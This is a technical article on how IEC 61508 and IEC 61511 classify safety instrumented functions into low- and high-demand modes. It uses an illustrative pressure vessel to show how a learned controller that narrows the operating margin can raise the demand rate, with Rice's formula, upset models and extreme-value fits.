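# How a learned controller can push a safety function from low-demand to high-demand mode

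## Safety functions, demands and two measures of reliability

A safety instrumented function, or safety function for short, automatically brings an industrial process to a safe state when a process variable passes a set limit. It consists of a sensor, a logic solver and a final element such as a valve. Refineries, chemical plants and offshore platforms use safety functions to protect against hazards such as high pressure and overfilled tanks. These functions are separate from the control system, which runs the process from minute to minute, and they are rarely needed. A safety function can go ten years before it has to act.

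Engineers therefore need a way to state the reliability of a system that almost never runs. Two international standards provide one. IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 is its counterpart for the process industry. Both classify safety functions by how often they have to act, which is no more than once a year in low-demand mode and more than once a year in high-demand mode. Each mode has its own measure of reliability. The designer has to choose the mode in advance, based on an assumption about how the process will behave. If the process later runs differently, that assumption can turn out to be wrong even though every part of the safety function works as before. This might happen, for example, if a controller learns to run the process close to its limits.

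### One demand, from rising pressure to closed valve

In this example, whose figures are all illustrative, gas enters a vessel through a feed line and leaves through an outlet valve. The control system measures the pressure and makes small adjustments to the outlet valve to hold the pressure at a target some way below 30 bar. The safety function acts at 30 bar, which is called the trip setpoint. The operating margin is the difference between the normal pressure and the trip setpoint.

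Now the outlet valve sticks half closed. Gas comes in faster than it leaves, so the pressure climbs. The control system sends the valve a stronger signal to open, without effect. An operator may see the alarm and cut the feed by hand. If nobody does, the pressure reaches 30 bar and the safety function acts without the control system. A second pressure transmitter, used only by the safety function, sends its reading to the logic solver, a computer dedicated to comparing that reading with 30 bar. The logic solver cuts the power to a small pilot valve, which releases the air holding a large shutdown valve open. A spring then closes the shutdown valve, and the feed stops. Final elements of this sort typically consist of a pilot valve and a shutdown valve, according to *Concepts and Requirements*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU).

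The logic solver acts by removing power so that a power cut also closes the valve, which interrupts production but leaves the vessel safe. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, gives the example of changing a relay to act when power is removed to show how a designer can turn a dangerous failure into a safe one.

The safety function has just met a demand. Course notes from NTNU define a demand as an event or condition that requires the function to act, either to prevent an undesired event or to reduce its consequences. The demand rate is the number of demands per year. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* traces demands in the process industry either to a failure of the control system or to an event, such as a fire, that the control system cannot manage. A demand is a problem in the process and does not imply a fault in the safety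 function, but the accident occurs only when both are present at the same time.

### Hidden failures and proof tests

Suppose the shutdown valve had rusted open two months before the outlet valve stuck. Nobody would have noticed, because the valve is normally open and a seized valve looks the same from the control room as a working one. The fault would become visible only when the pressure passed 30 bar and the feed kept flowing.

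A dangerous undetected failure is a fault that would stop the safety function from acting and stays hidden until a test or a demand reveals it. Whether a failure is dangerous depends on what the function has to do. Lundteigen points out that a valve's failure to close is dangerous where closing is the safe action and harmless where the safe action is to open. A failure is undetected if the automatic diagnostics miss it. If a transmitter's signal drops out of its normal electrical range, the diagnostics detect the fault at once and technicians can repair it within hours. A hidden failure can last for months, so Lundteigen's formulas include only hidden failures and omit those that are quickly repaired.

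A proof test is a periodic test meant to reveal hidden dangerous failures. Technicians might, for instance, feed the logic solver a signal above the trip setpoint and watch whether the valve closes. The vessel's safety function suffers dangerous undetected failures at a rate of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one in about 28 years. After ten years without a test, it would have about a 30% chance of being out of action. If technicians test it every 2,190 hours (four times a year) and repair any failure they find, that chance returns to zero each quarter and never exceeds 0.9%. Plotted over time, it forms a saw-tooth curve, lowest just after a test and highest just before the next one. The same pattern appears in the notes to the standard's definitions, which *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces in full.

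### PFDavg and PFH

PFDavg is the average probability that the safety function fails to act when a demand comes. On the saw-tooth curve it is the average height. If hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability that the function has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt). As long as λt is small, this is very nearly λt, a straight line. Over a test interval of length τ the line climbs from zero to λτ, and its average is half of that:

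PFDavg ≈ λτ / 2

We can derive the formula without the exponential. A failure is as likely to happen early in a test interval as late, so on average it stays hidden for half an interval. Multiplying that time by the failure rate gives the fraction of time the function is unavailable, which is also the probability that the function has failed when a demand arrives at a random moment. Lundteigen considers this linear approximation sound when λτ is well below 0.1. For the vessel, λτ is 0.009, and the approximation overstates PFDavg by about 0.3%.

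PFH is the average frequency of dangerous failures of the safety function per hour. The abbreviation is a leftover from "probability of dangerous failure per hour", a term that the current IEC 61508 no longer uses, and the quantity is a frequency and not a probability. For a single channel, meaning one sensor, one logic solver and one valve with no spare for any of them, the formula is even shorter:

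PFH ≈ λ

In *Calculation of PFH*, Rausand and Lundteigen calculate PFH by dividing the expected number of failures in one test interval, 1 − e^(−λτ), by the interval length τ. When λτ is small, the expected number is approximately λτ, so PFH is approximately λ and does not depend on τ. Halving the proof-test interval therefore halves the PFDavg of a single channel but barely changes its PFH.

Their derivation assumes that at most one failure occurs per interval and that the operator stops the process as soon as the diagnostics report a fault. If the operator keeps the process running during the repair, a detected failure can be dangerous too. For a 24-hour repair and a demand every week, Rausand and Lundteigen estimate a chance of about 14% that a demand arrives before the repair is complete.

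Two measures are needed because what usually happens to a hidden failure depends on how often demands occur. When demands are years apart, a test will probably reveal the failure before a demand does, so the relevant measure is the fraction of time the function spends in a failed state. If demands are only days apart, almost every failure meets a demand before the next test, and the frequency of failures matters instead. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish the two modes this way, though they also ask their students why the boundary should be exactly one demand a year.

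IEC 61508 uses both measures to determine a function's safety integrity level (SIL), which is one of four bands of required reliability. It pairs PFDavg with low-demand mode and PFH with high-demand and continuous modes. In continuous mode, the function acts all the time as part of normal operation.

| SIL | PFDavg (low-demand mode) | PFH, per hour (high-demand or continuous mode) |
|---|---|---|
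| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

Each step up in SIL lowers the failure limits in the table by a factor of ten. The table is easy to misread. Lundteigen's worked example places a PFDavg of 7.45 × 10⁻⁴ in SIL 2, but by the table it belongs in SIL 3. There is no SIL 0, and a function that fails in more than one demand out of ten does not count as a safety function under the standard. Lundteigen notes that the committee never published its exact reasons for choosing these bands, and she suggests that it used steps of ten partly because the underlying data are uncertain.

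The table follows the second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, which is still the latest published edition. The 61508 Association expects a third edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Part 2 of that edition reached the final-draft stage on 29 May 2026, according to *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, a catalogue entry from DPS, the Albanian standards body. The set of IEC 61511 standards for the process industry, on sale since February 2026, still contains the main part from 2016 with its 2017 amendment (Standards.ie, *IEC 61511:2026 SER*, 2026).

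### The high-pressure trip in figures

The vessel's safety function has a single channel and fails if any one of its parts fails. The parts' failure rates therefore add up, and their contributions to PFDavg also add up, to a very good approximation. The rates come from *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* by Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), who call them hypothetical but not far from those in the PDS data handbook, a collection of reliability data. Their safety function opens a valve to a flare, whereas the one on the vessel closes a feed line.

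| Part | Dangerous undetected failures per hour | Contribution to PFDavg with a test every 2,190 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Logic solver | 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Shutdown valve | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| Whole function | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |

A PFDavg of 4.5 × 10⁻³ lies in the SIL 2 band. At this value, the function is unavailable for an average of about 39 hours a year and would fail on roughly one demand in 220. The valve contributes nearly three quarters of the PFDavg.

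Whether a PFDavg of 4.5 × 10⁻³ is good enough depends on how often demands occur. The designer of the example assumed 0.1 demands a year, or one in ten years. This is at the top of the usual range for low-demand functions, which *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (Brissaud and Oliveira, 2015) gives as one demand in ten years to one in 10,000 years. The hazard rate is the number of times per year that a demand occurs while the safety function is in a failed state. When demands are rare, it equals the demand rate times PFDavg: 0.1 × 4.5 × 10⁻³ = 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or one event in about 2,200 years. The design therefore meets the example's tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻³ a year, or one event in 1,000 years, by a factor of about two. That tolerable rate was set without credit for a relief valve or any other protection behind the trip.

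A factor of two is a small margin, and changes in two of the inputs could remove it even if the process did not change. One is the test interval. If the plant tested once a year instead of every quarter, PFDavg would rise to 1.8 × 10⁻², which is in the SIL 1 band, and the hazard rate would rise to 1.8 × 10⁻³ a year, which is above the tolerable value.

The other is the quality of the test, because the simple formula assumes that every proof test finds every hidden failure. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance that the British safety regulator wrote for its inspectors, explains why real tests miss some. Technicians cannot test some parts without destroying them or exposing people to pressure or toxic material, and some test methods do not check for every way a part can fail. In one set of cases, Brissaud and Oliveira assumed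 that proof tests catch 90% of hidden failures and that the other 10% go unrevealed for the full eight years of the calculation. Applying the same assumption to the vessel, still with quarterly tests, again gives a PFDavg of about 1.8 × 10⁻². The missed 10% contributes more to this figure than the 90% that the tests catch, because it has much longer to accumulate. Brissaud and Oliveira also ran their case study through four different modelling methods and got very similar results, which suggests that the weak point in such a figure is its inputs rather than the mathematics.

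The failure rates also call for caution. Lundteigen observes that manufacturers' figures leave out faults from poor installation, wrong specification or careless maintenance, and she expects such faults to contribute more in operation than random wear does. In the example, the rates are taken as given and the tests are assumed to be perfect, so only the demands vary.

The same hardware gets a different result in the other column of the SIL table, where its PFH of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour falls in the SIL 1 band. With one demand in ten years, the standard gives no reason to use that column.

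A learned controller is one whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program tries out actions and adjusts towards those that earn a higher numerical reward. The controller acts through the control system, so on the vessel it would choose the target pressure or move the outlet valve. It is not part of the safety function, and installing it does not change the trip setpoint, the shutdown valve or the test schedule. But the demand rate depends on how the process runs, so a learned controller could raise it, for example to ten demands a year, and the figures above would need to be checked at that rate.

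## Where the once-a-year boundary comes from and what counts as a demand

At ten demands a year instead of the assumed one in ten years, the vessel's safety function would move from low-demand to high-demand mode.

### Low-demand, high-demand and continuous mode

Intertek (2026) quotes the definitions of the three modes from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. In low-demand and high-demand mode, the safety function acts only on demand, and the two modes differ only in how often demands occur. In continuous mode, the function keeps the equipment in a safe state as part of normal operation.

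When a continuous-mode function fails, a hazard follows without any separate demand, unless something else prevents it. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* reproduces a 2005 explanation by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes both standards. The explanation's examples of continuous mode include furnace burner control and aircraft fly-by-wire control. The vessel's safety function would not become continuous at ten demands a year, because it would still be idle for weeks between demands.

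IEC 61511 gained the same three modes later. Its 2003 edition, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1* (2009), had only a demand mode and a continuous mode. According to a note in that edition, if demands came more than once a year, the hazard rate could not exceed the function's dangerous failure rate, and the criteria for continuous mode would normally be appropriate.

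The 2016 edition split demand mode into low and high. Ed Marszal, who has worked since 1994 on ISA 84, the American committee for this standard, discusses the new definitions in a podcast from Kenexis, the consultancy he heads. He calls high-demand and continuous mode "a distinction without a difference" because engineers analyse both by failure frequency. He makes an exception for fast automatic diagnostics, which in high-demand mode may reveal a failure in time for a repair before the next demand. In continuous mode, the consequence follows as soon as the function fails.

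### The proof-test criterion of 1998

The first edition of IEC 61508, published by IEC (1998) and withdrawn in 2010, also compared demands with proof tests. A function was in low-demand mode only if demands came no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as proof tests. Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation And High* reproduces the IEC's explanation of this rule. If T is the time between tests, the proof-test criterion limits the demand rate to 2/T. With annual tests, that limit is two demands a year, so the once-a-year condition is stricter. The proof-test criterion matters only when tests are more than two years apart. For example, a function tested every five years would count as high-demand above 0.4 demands a year.

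The IEC's explanation gives no reason for the factor of two, but the formulas for the two measures suggest one. In low-demand mode, the hazard rate is the demand rate D times PFDavg, or D × λT/2. When D equals 2/T, this equals λ, the rate at which the function fails. At any higher demand rate, the formula predicts more accidents than failures, which is impossible because an accident can happen only if the safety function has failed.

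*Can Functional Tests Be Replaced By Inspection After Demands?* (Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand, 2011) confirms that the second edition dropped the criterion in 2010. The old wording remains in the entry *mode of operation (SIL)* in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary. The criterion also appears in a different form in the process industry, which, according to exida's glossary entry *Mode (Low Demand)*, uses "low demand" to mean that demands come less than once every two proof-test intervals. The blog post *Are Your SIFs in High Demand?* quotes an equivalent rule from ISA-TR84.00.04, a technical report on the American version of IEC 61511.

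This newer rule is four times stricter than the one from 1998. The IEC allowed up to two demands per test interval, while exida allows at most one demand every two intervals. The two are easy to confuse. A September 2025 white paper by Lundteigen and colleagues gives the 1998 formula correctly but then paraphrases it as at least two proof tests between demands. The table shows the highest yearly demand rate that each rule counts as low.

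| Rule | Test every quarter | Test every year | Test every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, first edition (1998) | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| IEC 61508, second edition (2010) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two test intervals per demand (exida) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The vessel's safety function is tested quarterly, so under all three rules it is in low-demand mode at 0.1 demands a year and in high-demand mode at ten a year.

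The next edition of IEC 61508 will probably keep the three modes. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of the part on definitions, defines each separately. National committees had until 9 May 2025 to vote on it. The draft also adds definitions for artificial intelligence as a class of software technology. A catalogue entry for the draft gave 7 September 2026 as its publication date, but the 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027. For process plants, the IEC 61511 definitions of 2016 still apply.

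### Where the two SIL scales meet

The boundary at one demand a year fits the SIL table closely. Consider a function at the upper limit of SIL 1 in low-demand mode, with a PFDavg of 10⁻¹. If demands occur D times per hour, the hazard rate is D × 10⁻¹ per hour. The upper limit of SIL 1 in high-demand mode is a PFH of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The two are equal when

D = 10⁻⁵ / 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁴ per hour,

or one demand in 10,000 hours. The other three levels give the same answer, because both limits fall by a factor of ten at each step. A year has 8,760 hours, so 10,000 hours is a little under 14 months. Near one demand a year, a given SIL therefore allows about the same hazard rate in either column of the table.

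A given piece of hardware can still get a different SIL in each column. For a single channel, PFDavg is λτ/2 and PFH is λ, so their ratio is half the test interval. Each PFDavg limit in the table is 10,000 hours times the matching PFH limit, so the hardware sits at the same point within the bands on both scales only if it is tested every 20,000 hours, or about every 2.3 years. The vessel's function is tested every 2,190 hours, which gives a ratio of 1,095 hours. Relative to the bands, its PFDavg is therefore about nine times better than its PFH, so it falls in SIL 2 by PFDavg and SIL 1 by PFH.

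### Which measure applies in high-demand mode

IEC 61508 uses PFH for high-demand mode. Lundteigen and colleagues read IEC 61511 as allowing either PFD or PFH in that mode, and they find no guidance in IEC 61511 on how to choose between them.

The 2003 edition already offered this choice. It allowed designers to specify the required SIL of any demand-mode function from either table, provided that those who used the frequency table left the demand rate and the test interval out of the calculation. A September 2016 correction sheet (IEC, 2016) added a note to the current edition that the continuous-mode criteria, and hence PFH, will "normally be appropriate" in high-demand mode. The note does not describe the exceptions, so the white paper's complaint is still largely fair. The choice of table can change the SIL that a function needs and how often technicians have to test it.

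### Is once a year the right place for the line?

Marszal calls the one-year figure technically incorrect. He argues that the mode should depend on whether a test or a demand is more likely to reveal a failure first, so a fixed one-year figure works only if plants test about once a year. He gives the example of a plant that runs ten batches a day, tests its safety function before each one and has one demand a year. He would treat the function as low-demand because the plant tests it thousands of times for every demand. With two demands a year, the function would count as high-demand under the standard, even though a test would still reveal almost every failure first.

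Jin and colleagues propose a medium-demand mode between the existing two. It would have no fixed limits, but for subsea oil and gas equipment they suggest a range from one demand a year to one or two a month. They would keep PFDavg as the measure for this mode because they consider PFH too conservative at such rates. PFH is based on the assumption that every failure leads to an accident, although tests find some failures in time.

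There is still a good case for keeping a single number. Under the 1998 rule, a plant with one demand every two years could turn a low-demand function into a high-demand one just by lengthening its test interval from one year to five. Lundteigen and colleagues also object that two proof tests per demand becomes unrealistic when demands are frequent. Ten demands a year, for example, would require twenty tests.

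Moving the boundary would also break the match between the two SIL scales. If PFDavg applied up to twelve demands a year and PFH applied above that, the upper limit of SIL 2 just below the boundary would be a hazard rate of 0.12 a year, by the low-demand formula. Just above the boundary, the limit would be about 0.009 a year, lower by a factor of nearly 14.

The once-a-year rule seems good enough as a prompt to revisit the calculation. But all of these rules need a demand rate as input, so an incorrect rate can lead to the wrong classification.

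### What counts as a demand

Lundteigen and colleagues point out that IEC 61511 has no formal definition of a demand. In their case study, a demand occurs when the pressure reaches the setpoint. By that definition, every rise to 30 bar in the vessel is a demand, whether the cause is a stuck valve, an operator's mistake or a controller target that was too high. If the pressure climbs to 29.5 bar and an operator brings it back down, there is no demand.

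Not all of these demands are equally dangerous. Suppose the pressure overshoots to 30.2 bar and would have fallen again on its own. The safety function acts, so the event counts as a demand, but a stuck shutdown valve would not have led to an accident. If many demands are like this, multiplying the full demand rate by PFDavg overstates the hazard rate. To leave them out, the plant's operators need evidence that the pressure would have fallen on its own, which is hard to get once the safety function has closed the feed.

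In a spurious trip, the safety function acts when the process does not need it to, for instance because its pressure transmitter fails and reads too high. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 lists "spurious trip failure" as another name for a safe failure. A spurious trip is not a demand on the function that tripped, so a plant that counts every closure of its shutdown valve as a demand will overestimate the demand rate.

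It can, however, be a demand on a different safety function. King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* describes a drum that collects gas on its way to a flare and normally sends it to a compressor. If a trip valve closes when it should not, the pressure in the drum can rise until the drum's own high-pressure function has to act.

The last case is equipment that is also used for routine work. Jin and colleagues give the example of a blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves on top of an oil well. Drillers use one of its parts, the pipe ram, to hang off the drill pipe during normal work, and they rely on the same ram to stop an uncontrolled flow from the well. Jin and colleagues call the emergency a critical demand and the routine use a non-critical one, and they add the rates of both to get the total demand rate. The total can be in the high-demand range even when critical demands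 are rare. In that case they use PFDavg as the measure, because only critical demands can lead to an accident.

Routine use can make the equipment more reliable, since it may reveal a hidden failure before an emergency does. But it does not reveal every kind of failure. For example, hanging off a drill pipe shows that the ram moves, but not whether it would leak under pressure. On the vessel, operators might close the shutdown valve once a month to clean a filter. That would add 12 non-critical demands a year on the valve and none on the pressure sensor. The vessel's ten demands a year are all critical, because the pressure has reached 30 bar each time.

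### How designers arrive at a demand rate

The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 requires the hazard and risk assessment to record the assumptions behind it, including probable demand rates. The specification for the safety function must then list the assumed sources and rate of demand. Designers of a new plant have to estimate these figures because nobody has measured them.

The most common way to estimate the demand rate is layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The analyst takes one accident, such as a ruptured vessel, and lists the events that could start it, with a yearly frequency for each. The analyst then multiplies each frequency by the probability that each protection between the event and the accident fails. To get the demand rate, the analyst includes only the protections that act before the safety function and adds up the results for all the events. *Are Your SIFs in High Demand?* works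 through a case with four initiating failures, each with a frequency of 0.1 per year and no other protection in the way, which gives 0.4 demands per year.

A failure frequency of 0.1 a year is also customary for a control loop, which is a sensor, a controller and a valve that together hold one variable at its target. The vessel's demand rate has a single source, the failure of its pressure control loop.

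The 2003 edition does not let designers assume a dangerous failure rate lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour for a control system that places demands on a protection layer, unless the control system itself conforms to IEC 61511. This is 0.088 failures a year, or one in about 11 years, so the customary 0.1 is just within the limit. A designer therefore cannot claim, for example, that an ordinary control loop fails only once in a century.

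King observes that analysts who use LOPA tacitly assume low-demand mode. In his flare drum example, the project team expected another low-demand function until operators with experience of similar plants estimated about 22 demands a year.

Experts disagree about how common high-demand functions are. Marszal puts more than 99.9% of the process industry's safety functions in low-demand mode. King collected figures from specialists in five settings and concluded that high-demand functions could make up as much as 10%. The 10% figure comes from a sample of ten functions, one of which was high-demand. Across all five samples, 8 of 273 functions were high-demand, or about 3%, and some of the samples covered only selected functions. This is too little data to settle the question, but it suggests that high-demand functions are more common in some kinds of plant than Marszal estimates.

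### Demands without a failure

King's flare drum had three sources of demand: compressor trips, unwanted closure of the trip valve, and a gas feed larger than the compressor could handle. The first two were equipment events. The third can happen with every component working, so an analyst who listed only component failures would have missed it.

A learned controller can create demands in the same way. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 defines a failure as the end of a unit's ability to perform a required function. A controller that has learned to run the vessel at 29 bar because production is higher there still performs its function, perhaps better than its predecessor did. Some disturbances that used to peak at 28 bar will now reach 30 bar. No sensor, valve or computer has failed, so a list of initiating failures does not include these demands.

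Other wording in the standards encourages the same omission. Under the 2003 edition's definition of demand mode, a hazard arises only if there is also "a failure in the process or the BPCS" (basic process control system). The IEC's 2005 explanation likewise describes protection systems in chemical plants as responding to failures of the equipment or its control system.

The standard can be read more broadly. A note to its definition of failure allows designers to specify a function by the behaviour it must avoid, and any such behaviour is then a failure. If the specification for the vessel's controller stated that the pressure must never exceed 29.5 bar, every excursion above that value would be a failure, and the analyst would have to estimate how often it occurs. The standard also requires the risk assessment to consider normal operation and process upsets as well as breakdowns. So IEC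 61511 does not prevent an analyst from counting demands that a working controller causes. In practice, analysts miss these demands when they start from a list of things that break and nobody has specified what the controller must avoid.

The limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour does not close this gap, because it applies to the control system's failure rate and not to the demands the system causes while working. Suppose the vessel's control loop still fails once in ten years, while the learned controller brings the pressure to 30 bar an average of 9.9 times a year without any failure. The analyst's entry of 0.1 a year for the loop would be accurate and would comply with the limit. But the actual demand rate would be ten a year, so the analyst would have missed 99% of the demands.

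## How a smaller operating margin becomes a higher demand rate

The pressure in the vessel can reach the 30 bar setpoint in two ways while every part of the control system is working. It fluctuates constantly, and occasionally enough small rises coincide to take it to 30 bar. It can also overshoot after an upset, such as a sudden surge in the feed, before the controller brings it back. Both happen more often when the normal pressure moves closer to 30 bar, but at very different rates. These demands add to the 0.1 a year from control loop failures, which take the pressure to 30 bar from any starting point.

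### Rice's formula for a fluctuating pressure

The formula for fluctuation comes from the study of electrical noise at Bell Labs. Rice (1945), in *Mathematical Analysis of Random Noise*, calculated how often a random current rises through a given value, using a result by the mathematician Mark Kac. With pressure in place of current, the formula is

crossings per year = ν₀ × e^(−k²/2)

Here ν₀ is the number of times a year the pressure rises through its mean, and k is the operating margin divided by the pressure's standard deviation.

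In a very short time dt, a pressure rising at speed v passes 30 bar only if it starts less than v × dt below 30 bar. The crossing rate therefore depends on how much time the pressure spends close to 30 bar and how fast it rises there. If the pressure follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and its statistics stay the same over time, its speed at any instant is independent of its level. It then rises through 30 bar as fast, on average, as it rises through its mean, but it does so less often because it is rarely near 30 bar. At k standard deviations from the centre, a bell curve has e^(−k²/2) times its central height, which is the factor in the formula.

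*Gaussian integrals and Rice series in crossing distributions* (Lindgren, 2019) gives a general version that does not require the signal to be Gaussian or its statistics to be constant. It multiplies the signal's probability density at the chosen level by its average upward speed there, counting falling signals as zero. Using it requires knowing the density at 30 bar, where a well-run plant has almost no data. The Gaussian version instead extrapolates from fluctuations in normal operation.

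Published versions of the formula also differ by a factor of two. The one in *Counting of level crossings for inertial random processes* (2023) counts crossings in both directions. Only upward crossings are demands, so an engineer who uses that version has to halve the result.

### One bar closer to the setpoint

Suppose the vessel's pressure has a standard deviation of 1 bar and rises through its mean six times an hour, or 52,560 times a year.

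| Normal pressure (bar) | Operating margin (bar) | k | Demands a year from fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0.0008 |
| 24.87 | 5.13 | 5.13 | 0.1 |
| 25.34 | 4.66 | 4.66 | 1 |
| 25.86 | 4.14 | 4.14 | 10 |

At 24 bar, a designer can safely ignore fluctuation. At 24.87 bar, fluctuation causes as many demands as control loop failures do. At 1 bar higher, it causes a hundred times as many demands, about 99% of the total from these two sources.

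The increase is steep because k is squared in the exponent. Near k = 5, cutting the margin by 0.1 bar raises the demand rate by about two thirds. The other input, ν₀, matters much less. Doubling it doubles the demand rate, about as much as losing 0.14 bar of margin would.

Still, ν₀ can be hard to determine. Rice gives the example of broadband noise applied to a resistor and a capacitor in series. The formula gives an infinite number of crossings for the capacitor voltage because the signal is too jagged to have a slope. The simplest model of a vessel, in which a purely random flow fills a fixed volume, has the same problem. Rice expected the number to be finite in any physical system because other effects smooth out the fastest fluctuations. The number then depends on those effects and, at a plant, on the transmitter's filter and how often the logic solver reads the signal. The engineer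 should therefore count crossings of the mean in the signal that the safety function receives.

### Upsets and overshoots

The standard deviation on an ordinary day gives little information about upsets, which are separate events with their own causes. Ariamuthu Venkidasalapathy, Kravaris and Mannan (2019), in *Safety-centered process control design based on dynamic safe set*, trace disturbances that threaten safety to faults within the process and to abnormal situations in the units upstream and downstream. A simple model for them is

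demand rate = upset rate × probability that the overshoot exceeds the margin

The overshoot is how far the pressure rises above its normal value before the controller brings it back down. If overshoots follow an exponential distribution with mean θ, the probability that one exceeds a margin m is e^(−m/θ). Suppose the vessel has 12 upsets a year with a mean overshoot of 1 bar. A margin of 5 bar then gives 12 × e^(−5) = 0.08 demands a year, and a margin of 2 bar gives 12 × e^(−2) = 1.6. Reducing the margin by 3 bar multiplies the rate of these demands by 20, enough to move the safety function from low-demand to high-demand mode.

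The controller also affects the size of the overshoots. Ariamuthu Venkidasalapathy and colleagues studied a reactor with a heat-releasing reaction under two standard types of controller. They measured safety by the smallest distance between the normal operating point and the edge of the region from which the process can still return without breaking a limit. The controller settings greatly affected this distance.

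They also argue that a safety analysis should include the limits on what the controller can do. On the vessel, the main limit is the outlet valve. A controller that pushes more gas through the vessel may keep this valve almost fully open, which leaves little capacity for a surge. If the mean overshoot rises to 1.5 bar as a result, the demand rate doubles from 1.6 to 3.2 a year, even though the margin is still 2 bar.

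### Why the two models give such different answers

Reducing the margin from 5.13 to 4.14 bar multiplies the demands caused by fluctuation by 100, but those caused by upsets by only 2.7. In the Gaussian model of fluctuation, a large rise requires many small influences to raise the pressure at the same time, and each additional bar reduces the number of rises by a larger factor than the last. A single upset can cause the whole rise, and in the exponential model each additional bar reduces the number of overshoots by the same factor.

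A real pressure record contains both ordinary fluctuation and upsets. In the example, upsets cause more demands than fluctuation only when the margin exceeds about 5.2 bar. An engineer who fits a bell curve to ordinary operation and extrapolates to a wide margin will therefore miss most of the demands there.

The models also differ in what would happen if the safety function did not act. At a margin of 4.14 bar, fluctuation causes ten demands a year, but only about 1% of them would pass 31 bar. For upsets, the share is 37%. Fluctuation may produce many demands that are mostly harmless, but this depends on the Gaussian tail, the least certain part of the model.

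Real tails are rarely Gaussian, and upsets are only one reason. Another is that a control valve can do no more once it is fully open, so it corrects large deviations proportionally less than small ones. Pressure also fluctuates more in some periods than in others. Suppose the standard deviation of the vessel's pressure is 2 bar for 1% of the year, or 88 hours, and 1 bar the rest of the time. Over the whole year, the standard deviation is 1.015 bar, and at a margin of 5.13 bar Rice's formula gives 0.15 demands a year. But applying the formula to each period separately gives about 20 demands a year, almost all of them in those 88 hours.

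NASA's *Optimal Alarm Systems for Anomaly Detection*, which describes a project that used level crossings to design alarms, acknowledges that the linear and Gaussian assumptions may be invalid for many applications. Mathematicians have extended Rice's formula to other kinds of signal. *Rice Formula for processes with jumps and applications* (2012) covers signals that jump and lists earlier work on shot noise, which is a sum of pulses of random size at random times. A series of upsets is much like shot noise. These extensions could combine both routes in one calculation, but the engineer would still have to know how large the upsets are.

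### What extreme-value methods add

Extreme-value methods use only the largest values in a record and make no assumption about the shape of the rest. In the peaks-over-threshold method, the analyst picks a level well above normal, such as 27 bar, and records how far each excursion goes beyond it. For a wide range of processes, these excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution if the level is high enough:

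P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out. As ξ approaches zero, the distribution becomes exponential, as in the upset model. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative ξ puts an upper limit on the excess. The table shows the formula's results for the vessel's 12 upsets a year, with a scale of 1 bar and overshoots measured from the normal pressure.

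| Shape ξ | Demands a year at a 5 bar margin | Demands a year at a 2 bar margin |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 2.2 |

At a 5 bar margin, the assumed shape of the overshoot distribution determines whether the estimated demand rate is zero. Plant records can hardly show which shape is right, because in the exponential case an overshoot that large occurs only once in 12 years. At 2 bar, the estimates differ by a factor of about 2.4, and a few years of records would narrow the gap. The demand rate is therefore easier to estimate at the smaller margin, where it is higher.

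But such a fit describes the process under the controller that produced the data. A new controller responds differently to the same surge in the feed, so ten years of records from the old one may be a poor guide to how large the overshoots will be. Extreme-value methods are therefore more useful for tracking a learned controller once it is running than for predicting its demand rate beforehand.

### Two uses for steadier control

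If a better controller makes the pressure steadier, there should be fewer demands. Hansson and Hagander studied this case in *Existence of Minimum Upcrossing Controllers*, looking for the controller that minimizes the probability of a signal rising through a level. They proved that such a controller exists exactly when some controller can make the signal's variance, the square of the standard deviation, small enough.

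Suppose a learned controller halves the vessel's standard deviation from 1 bar to 0.5 bar. If the normal pressure stays at 24.87 bar, k doubles from 5.13 to 10.3, and demands from fluctuation practically disappear. But the controller can also raise the normal pressure to 27.43 bar, which halves the margin to 2.57 bar. Then k is 5.13 again, and fluctuation again causes 0.1 demands a year, because the controller has used the whole improvement to run at higher pressure. Whether a controller does this depends on what its training rewards.

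The total demand rate stays the same only if the controller also halves the overshoots. It may not, because steadier normal control does not make a surge from the upstream unit any smaller. If the mean overshoot is still 1 bar, the demands from upsets rise from 0.07 to 0.92 a year. With fluctuation and control-loop failures included, the total rises from about 0.3 to 1.1 a year, just over the boundary between the modes, even though k is unchanged.

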